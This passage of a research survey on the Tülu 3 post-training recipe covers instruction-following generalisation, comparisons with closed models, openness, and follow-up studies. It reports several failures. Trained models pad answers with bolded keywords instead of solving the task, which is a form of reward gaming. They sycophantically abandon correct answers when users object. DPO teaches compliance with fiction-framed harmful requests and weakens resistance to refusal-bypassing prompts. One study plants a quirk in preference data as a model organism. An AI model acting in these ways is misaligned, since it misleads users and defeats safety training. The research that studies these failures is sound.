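| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 88.0 | 34.5 |

Lambert and colleagues conclude that models in general overfit to IFEval. The gap between IFEval and IFEval-OOD scores alone doesn't prove that, because the new constraints may be harder, and the alphabet one surely is. The persona data in the SFT mix is better evidence. It added 19 points on IFEval, but on IFEval-OOD the 8B model scored 17.6 with it and 18.0 without it. Difficulty can't explain why nearly 30,000 examples of following instructions precisely didn't help with new ones, so the model had learned only the 25 constraint types it practised.

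Other skills carried over unevenly. These are the 8B model's scores after SFT and at the end of training.

| Skill | Development benchmark | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU: 65.9 to 68.2 | GPQA: 31.9 to 35.7 |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard: 67.9 to 66.0 | AGIEval: 56.2 to 59.3 |
| Maths | MATH: 31.5 to 43.7 | DeepMind Mathematics: 32.3 to 35.4 |
| Coding | HumanEval: 86.2 to 83.9 | BigCodeBench: 11.5 to 7.4 |
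| Instruction following | IFEval: 72.8 to 82.4 | IFEval-OOD: 17.6 to 24.3 |

Lambert and colleagues say the pipeline "generalizes well", and four of the five unseen scores rose. In maths, though, the gain was about three-quarters smaller on the unseen test. They attribute this to the model's habit of writing mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting code, even where the test didn't want it, which disrupted both its reasoning and the extraction of its answers. The shortfall came mainly from DPO, which added 10.5 points on MATH but only 0.7 on DeepMind Mathematics. RLVR, the training on checkable rewards, added 1.7 and 2.4 points, so its small maths gain carried over at 8B. On IFEval-OOD, it added only 0.4 points.

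### Against Llama 3.1 Instruct

On the development suite, Tülu 3 beats Llama 3.1 Instruct by about two points at both sizes. The unseen suite reverses the order.

| Unseen benchmark | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 35.7 | 28.8 | 48.0 | 43.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 44.3 | 49.1 | 65.8 | 68.3 |
| AGIEval | 59.3 | 64.2 | 75.0 | 77.8 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 35.4 | 39.3 | 49.8 | 62.4 |
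| BigCodeBench | 7.4 | 15.5 | 21.6 | 26.4 |
| IFEval-OOD | 24.3 | 26.1 | 27.8 | 34.5 |
| HREF | 32.7 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 45.6 |
| Average | 34.2 | 36.4 | 47.2 | 51.3 |

Tülu 3 leads only on GPQA. Lambert and colleagues note that Meta may have used some of these benchmarks to develop its models, which would make the comparison unfair. Meta could not have done this with IFEval-OOD and HREF, because the Tülu 3 team created them after Llama 3.1 came out, yet Llama leads on both. HREF may still favour Llama because a Llama 3.1 model judges most of the responses. Neither objection applies to IFEval-OOD, where a program checks the responses.

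The reversal is partly due to differences in what the two suites test. Safety and AlpacaEval 2 account for about four-fifths of Tülu 3's lead on the development suite at 8B and for all of it at 70B. The unseen suite doesn't test safety, where Tülu 3 is clearly stronger. On the remaining skills, Meta's models were at least as good.

### IFBench

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) took up the instruction-following problem in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, which introduced IFBench, a test with 300 prompts and 58 constraints, many of them taken from IFEval-OOD. When it came out, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50 percent. The researchers also wrote 29 separate constraints for training, each with a program to check it.

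They continued training the Tülu 3 8B DPO model with GRPO on these constraints and IFEval's 25. The model's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The original RLVR stage had raised the same model to only 28.9 on IFBench. On constraints about the choice of words, such as using no word twice, accuracy rose from 7.0 to 48.1 percent.

Training on more varied constraints helped. Models trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints did better than those trained on prompts with up to three, even though no IFBench prompt has more than two. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse when tested on limits of 1 to 20, but one trained on a range wider than the test's did as well as, or better than, one trained on exactly the test's range.

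Reasoning before answering seems to help too. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model to reason first, without SFT or DPO beforehand, it scored 54.1 on IFBench, almost ten points above the Tülu model. It was also allowed much longer responses, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

These results show that the skill can generalise, within limits. The same researchers wrote both sets of constraints, and they aimed the training set at copying, counting and formatting, which IFBench also tests. So the model learned to handle new constraints of familiar kinds. In a separate comparison on identical prompts, GRPO beat DPO by ten points on IFEval but by only 1.3 on IFBench (30.6 against 29.3), so reinforcement learning's advantage there was mostly on constraints the models had practised.

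The training also made the answers worse. The Tülu model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. GPT-4.1 rated how well the responses answered the prompts with the constraints removed, and it rated those from before the training higher. In one example, the prompt asks what discount would maximise a flower shop's profit and adds requirements about keywords, length and highlighting. As in the pen example, and despite the better-designed training, the model repeated the keywords in bold and did not solve the problem.

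To fix this, Pyatkin and colleagues brought back the reward model. Let V be the reward from the checks and S the reward model's score for the response. If V is above zero, the final reward is V + 1 when S is above 7 (roughly the average score) and V − 0.5 otherwise. For example, a response with V = 1 gets 2 if it also answers the question well and 0.5 if it doesn't, while a response that fails the checks gets no bonus.

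| Tülu 3 8B model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained on checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained on checks and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Pyatkin and colleagues call the mixed reward a good solution and describe its instruction-following scores as "slightly lower". On IFBench, however, the scores lost more than three-quarters of the gain. The mixed reward restored most of the lost response quality, so it may be worthwhile for a chat assistant, but it did not remove the conflict between instruction following and response quality.

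The mixed reward includes a reward model's scores, which the Tülu 3 team had found only add noise, but the tasks differ. In a GSM8K problem, the final number is most of what the user wants, so a reward model has little to add. A keyword count measures almost none of a response's quality, so something else has to judge the rest.

Models have become much better at IFBench's 58 constraints since mid-2025. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks Grok 4.3 first on its *IFBench Benchmark* page with 83.3 percent, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9 percent each. It is less certain that current models are equally good at unpublished constraints, because the IFBench checking code has been public since 2025 and developers can train on it, as they did with IFEval.

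## How does the recipe compare with closed ones, and what did its release allow researchers to do?

The Tülu 3 team set out to beat Meta's Llama 3.1 assistants, as Lambert and colleagues wrote at the launch. Meta had outlined its training process, which used several rounds of SFT and DPO and had people compare responses, but it didn't publish the prompts or the comparisons. The Tülu 3 recipe runs each stage once and uses GPT-4o to compare responses.

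Money and staff explain part of the difference. Lambert and colleagues put Meta's post-training team at about 200 people, while the Tülu 3 report has 23 authors. Lambert and colleagues also say that open groups cannot afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000.

### Scores against closed models

In 2024, Tülu 3 70B's average score on the development suite was slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Haiku's and much higher than GPT-4o mini's. The first row below gives the published averages, and the other two give averages that exclude benchmarks with doubtful scores.

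| Benchmarks included | Tülu 3 70B | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 76.2 | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| Without BigBenchHard and TruthfulQA | 76.2 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
| Also without DROP | 76.4 | 76.3 | 74.2 |

Lambert and colleagues did not measure every closed-model score themselves. They took Haiku's BigBenchHard score from Anthropic's documentation. Where a model's answers had serious formatting errors, or no published score existed, they estimated the score statistically from the other scores in the table. They did this for both models on TruthfulQA and for GPT-4o mini on BigBenchHard. Without those two benchmarks, Haiku is slightly ahead.

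Most of Tülu 3's lead over GPT-4o mini comes from DROP, a reading test, and BigBenchHard. GPT-4o mini scored 36.3 on DROP, about half the score of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it probably failed to give its answers in the expected format. Lambert and colleagues write in their abstract that Tülu 3 surpasses Haiku, but they later describe the 70B model as "approaching" it, which fits the numbers better.

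The 405B model averaged 80.7, just below GPT-4o's 81.6. AlpacaEval 2, where another OpenAI model is the judge, accounts for all of that gap.

Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can check whether their models were trained on the test questions. If they were, the comparison is unfair to Tülu 3. But the same doubt applies to Tülu 3's base model, Llama 3.1, because Meta has not published its pretraining data. The Tülu 3 team decontaminated only the data it added.

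These scores are no guide to the gap today. Lambert (2026) describes how recipes have changed in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University. DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the centre of post-training in 2025. In 2026 several developers began training many specialist models and distilling them into one, which learns from the specialists while writing its own responses. Xiaomi introduced the method, and Lambert lists DeepSeek V4 and the latest GPT models among those that use it. The Tülu 3 team had also trained specialists, but only to estimate how high each score could go.

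The scale of post-training has changed even more. Lambert cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing rose from 5 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in late 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67 to 7 percent. Each attempt at a task also takes longer. In one Microsoft training run, the median attempt at a maths or science problem took 7 minutes, and the median software-engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

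### How open is "fully open"?

When Ai2 announced its later model family, *Olmo 3* (2025), it called a base model fully open if its training data, code and weights were all public. Tülu 3's post-training meets that standard. The team released a checkpoint after every stage at all three model sizes, the SFT data, a preference mix for each size and the RLVR prompts. It also released the reward model and the code for training, testing and decontamination.

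The finished models do not meet the standard, because Llama 3.1's pretraining data is secret. A researcher can find out whether a behaviour appeared during SFT or DPO, but cannot trace one that was there before SFT back to the pretraining data.

The recipe also relies on GPT-4o, which generated much of the SFT data and judged most of the preference pairs. Its outputs are in the released files, but only OpenAI can inspect the model itself. OpenAI's terms of service may also be a legal obstacle. Lambert and colleagues note that the terms keep closed laboratories from training on GPT-4's responses, which is partly why those laboratories use their own models' responses.

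People wrote many of the prompts, but the team collected no new human preference labels for training. Researchers can therefore use the files to study how DPO works with GPT-4o's preferences, but not to learn how using human preferences would have changed the results.

Computing is a smaller obstacle, at least for the 8B model. Its final runs took 192 GPU-hours for SFT, 80 for DPO and 520 for RLVR, or 792 in total. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is about $2,000. For the 70B model, SFT alone took 3,200 GPU-hours, and the 405B model needed 256 GPUs at once. These figures exclude the trial runs used to develop the recipe, which a group reusing it can skip.

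### Safety after each stage

The released checkpoints show when a behaviour changes. These are the averages on the six safety benchmarks.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO lowered the average at every size. But the 8B model's score on XSTest, which also penalises refusing harmless requests, rose from 90.4 to 93.3 between SFT and the end of training. The model became better at telling dangerous requests from similar harmless ones, but worse at resisting prompts designed to bypass its refusals.

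The preference data included prompts from three safety datasets, so a shortage of safety prompts is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The ratings may be a better explanation. None of GPT-4o's four scores measured whether an answer could do harm, so a helpful answer to a dangerous request could score higher than a refusal.

The unseen suite has no safety test, so all these safety scores come from benchmarks the team watched while choosing its data. They may overstate how safe the models are against unfamiliar attacks. The final 8B and 70B models still score at least ten points above Meta's assistants of the same size.

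### Sycophancy and the choice of teachers

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used Tülu 3's checkpoints and preference prompts to study sycophancy, another side effect. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model could answer correctly, then objected to the answers in eleven ways. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that a model gave up.

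In the official 8B model, the rate fell slightly from SFT to DPO. The researchers then kept the prompts but replaced the responses, using Qwen3 32B to write every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B to write every rejected one. Training the Tülu SFT model on these pairs more than doubled its rate.

This is the delta-learning method, which matched GPT-4o's labels on benchmark averages at much lower cost. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic. Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and DPO also passes that difference on to the trained model. Geng and colleagues used Qwen models much closer in size, so the effect may be weaker in their data.

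To test the explanation, Blank and colleagues trained fifteen models on responses from different pairs of teachers. Let s_C be the sycophancy rate of the model that writes the chosen responses and s_R that of the model that writes the rejected ones. They predicted the trained model's rate from

ln(s_C / s_R)

This measure is 0 if the teachers give in equally often, and ln 22.5, or about 3.1, for the two Qwen3 models. It explained 76 percent of the variation between the fifteen trained models, which used the prompts and SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3, a successor to Tülu 3. With the Qwen3 pair, the sycophancy rate was 35 percent, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels cut it to 0.6 percent, which is strong evidence that the contrast between teachers causes the effect.

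*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) looks for sycophancy in open datasets by measuring how their text affects Olmo 3's internal activity. In a version of the Tülu 3 preference data with responses from two Qwen3 models, 10.6 percent of samples exceed the paper's cutoff on this measure, compared with 2.5 percent of all samples. But 24.2 percent of samples in OpenHermes 2.5, a supervised fine-tuning dataset, also exceed it, so preference data may not be the only source of sycophancy.

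### OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

Ai2 applied the Tülu 3 recipe to its own base models, first OLMo 2 in November 2024 and then, with many changes, Olmo 3 in November 2025. Ai2 publishes the pretraining data for these models, and the lack of such data was the largest gap in Tülu 3's openness. Olmo 3's training still relies on other developers' models. Its Dolci preference data contains 125,000 pairs from two Qwen3 models, 125,000 that were judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 longer conversations.

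Much of the later alignment research uses these successors. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies how writing about AI affects models trained on it. It reuses Olmo 3's SFT and DPO data, including 6,667 pairs credited to Tülu 3. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* tracks the values expressed in Olmo's responses over the course of post-training.

Public intermediate checkpoints also allow researchers to change one stage and rerun it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a study of models with deliberately planted quirks, started from the SFT checkpoint of a small OLMo 2 model, altered about 1.2 percent of the preference data so that the chosen responses mentioned Italian food, and then ran DPO. It also planted the quirk in the finished DPO model. How the quirk was planted strongly affected how well interpretability tools worked, so testing the tools on an artificially modified model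 may not predict how well they work on a model that learned the behaviour in normal training.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

During DPO, OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with some harmful requests that it had refused before. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire looked for the cause with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Removing the preference pairs that the probe flagged and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63 percent. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced it by 78 percent, which suggests that many were mislabelled.

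The same approach failed on sycophancy. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 flagged pairs from Olmo 3's data with little effect. Only 11 examples in the dataset had a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Developers can delete the bad examples behind a fault when there is a limited set of them, but some faults are spread thinly across the data.

Goodfire then tried to predict, before any training, how a preference dataset would change a model. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) finetuned Llama 3.1 8B, the base of the smallest Tülu 3 model, on Olmo 3's SFT data. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that ideally each respond to one concept. For each pair in Dolci, they recorded which features were more active on the chosen response than on the rejected one. If features for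 refusing are usually more active on the rejected response, for instance, DPO should make the model refuse less.

They then ran DPO and compared the model's responses before and after. The predictions explained 90 percent of the variation in how much groups of features changed. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt did worse, at 58 percent. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so it is less clear how well the method would predict behaviour on unrelated prompts.

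The researchers correctly predicted, among other things, that the model would become less safe. They found preference pairs in which the prompt presented a harmful request as fiction, the chosen response complied, and the rejected response refused. Goodfire's own summary, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports the same kind of safety loss in a 70B Llama model after DPO on Tülu 3's data. This supports the Tülu 3 team's finding that safety scores dropped.

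Bhalla and colleagues tried several remedies, such as removing the pairs responsible or subtracting a feature's score from the reward. According to Goodfire, targeted changes prevented the safety loss while keeping a similar gain in general performance. The changes only partly reduced invented web links in answers on sensitive topics and flattery in response to nonsensical physics. Goodfire sells a product based on this research, so an independent test would be useful.

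In September 2026, Ai2 presented the study as a case for open post-training. Leon Bergen, one of its authors, says there that his team could change one component and measure the effect against Ai2's official checkpoints. Outside researchers could not do that with a closed model.

### Bugs in the baselines

Pyatkin's later work gives another argument for openness. She and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zürich share senior authorship of *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests the order of stages that Tülu 3 follows, with SFT first and reinforcement learning afterwards, though it does not use Tülu 3's files. Several papers had reported better results from mixed-policy methods, which combine the two stages.

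The researchers found that two software bugs had weakened the SFT models in those comparisons. To save memory, training software often processes a batch in small parts and adds up the corrections before updating the model. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, passed on only the first part's corrections. If a batch was split into eight parts, seven-eighths of the examples would have had no effect. The second bug, in the OpenRLHF framework, was the same averaging error that the Tülu 3 team had found in its own SFT.

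| SFT of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| With both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |

With correct SFT followed by reinforcement learning, the model averaged 57.0 on maths, compared with 53.2 for the best published mixed-policy method. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 43.7 and 21.5. Outside maths, one mixed-policy method, SRFT, still led by 62.5 to 59.9. Limozin and colleagues attribute SRFT's weak baseline to poor training settings rather than to the bugs.

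Public code let researchers find and fix the errors. But it had also spread the DeepSpeed bug, which dates from September 2024, to other training frameworks, so openness helps only if someone checks the code.

### Can open work keep up?

Pyatkin argued for open research in September 2025 on the Women in AI Research podcast, in an episode listed as "Open Science and LLMs" (*All Episodes*). Asked whether open models can outperform closed ones like Claude 3.5, she explained how mixing and filtering data affect performance. The podcast's summary says she believes AI research is about building a community as well as models and benchmarks (Women in AI Research, 2025). In a talk abstract, Pyatkin calls her programme "responsible post-training" and includes critical evaluation and broader generalisation in it.

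By late 2026, other advocates of open models were worried about access. Lambert argues that complete, frontier-level post-training is quickly moving out of reach, as pretraining did around the start of 2023. Ai2's own compute use shows the trend. Ai2 produced Olmo 3.1 Think 32B by extending one reinforcement-learning run by 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. That is more than 200 times what RLVR took for Tülu 3 8B, a model a quarter of the size. The extra training raised the model's IFBench score by more than 20 points, so a group that cannot pay for such runs misses a large improvement.

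Data is also scarce. Writing for the open-model developer Open Athena, Hall (2026) points out in *There is no posttraining data commons* that pretraining could draw on decades of public documents, while reinforcement learning needs tasks. Each task requires an environment to act in, a goal, tools and a grader. Tülu 3's maths problems needed only a question and a stored answer, but software tasks are much harder to build. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, began with over 90,000 proposed code changes from public projects and ended with 2,294 usable tasks. OpenAI had developers review 1,699 of these, and they flagged more than two-thirds for problems such as vague instructions or unfair tests.

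Open Athena has nonetheless built its own fully open model, Snowball. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The team recorded the data, code and design decisions for more than 100 post-trained versions, which preserves more of the development history than Tülu 3's checkpoints from each stage.

The gap between open and closed recipes matters more for some research than for other research. Blank and colleagues used 7B and 8B models to study how preference data spreads sycophancy, at a cost that a university can afford. Faults that arise only when a model works on a task for hours are harder to study this way, because open groups lack both the tasks and the computing power. Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, lists open reinforcement-learning environments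 and how training forms a model's character among the most neglected research questions. He thinks enough funding could solve the shortage of resources, and has founded a non-profit, Trillium Labs, to work on post-training.
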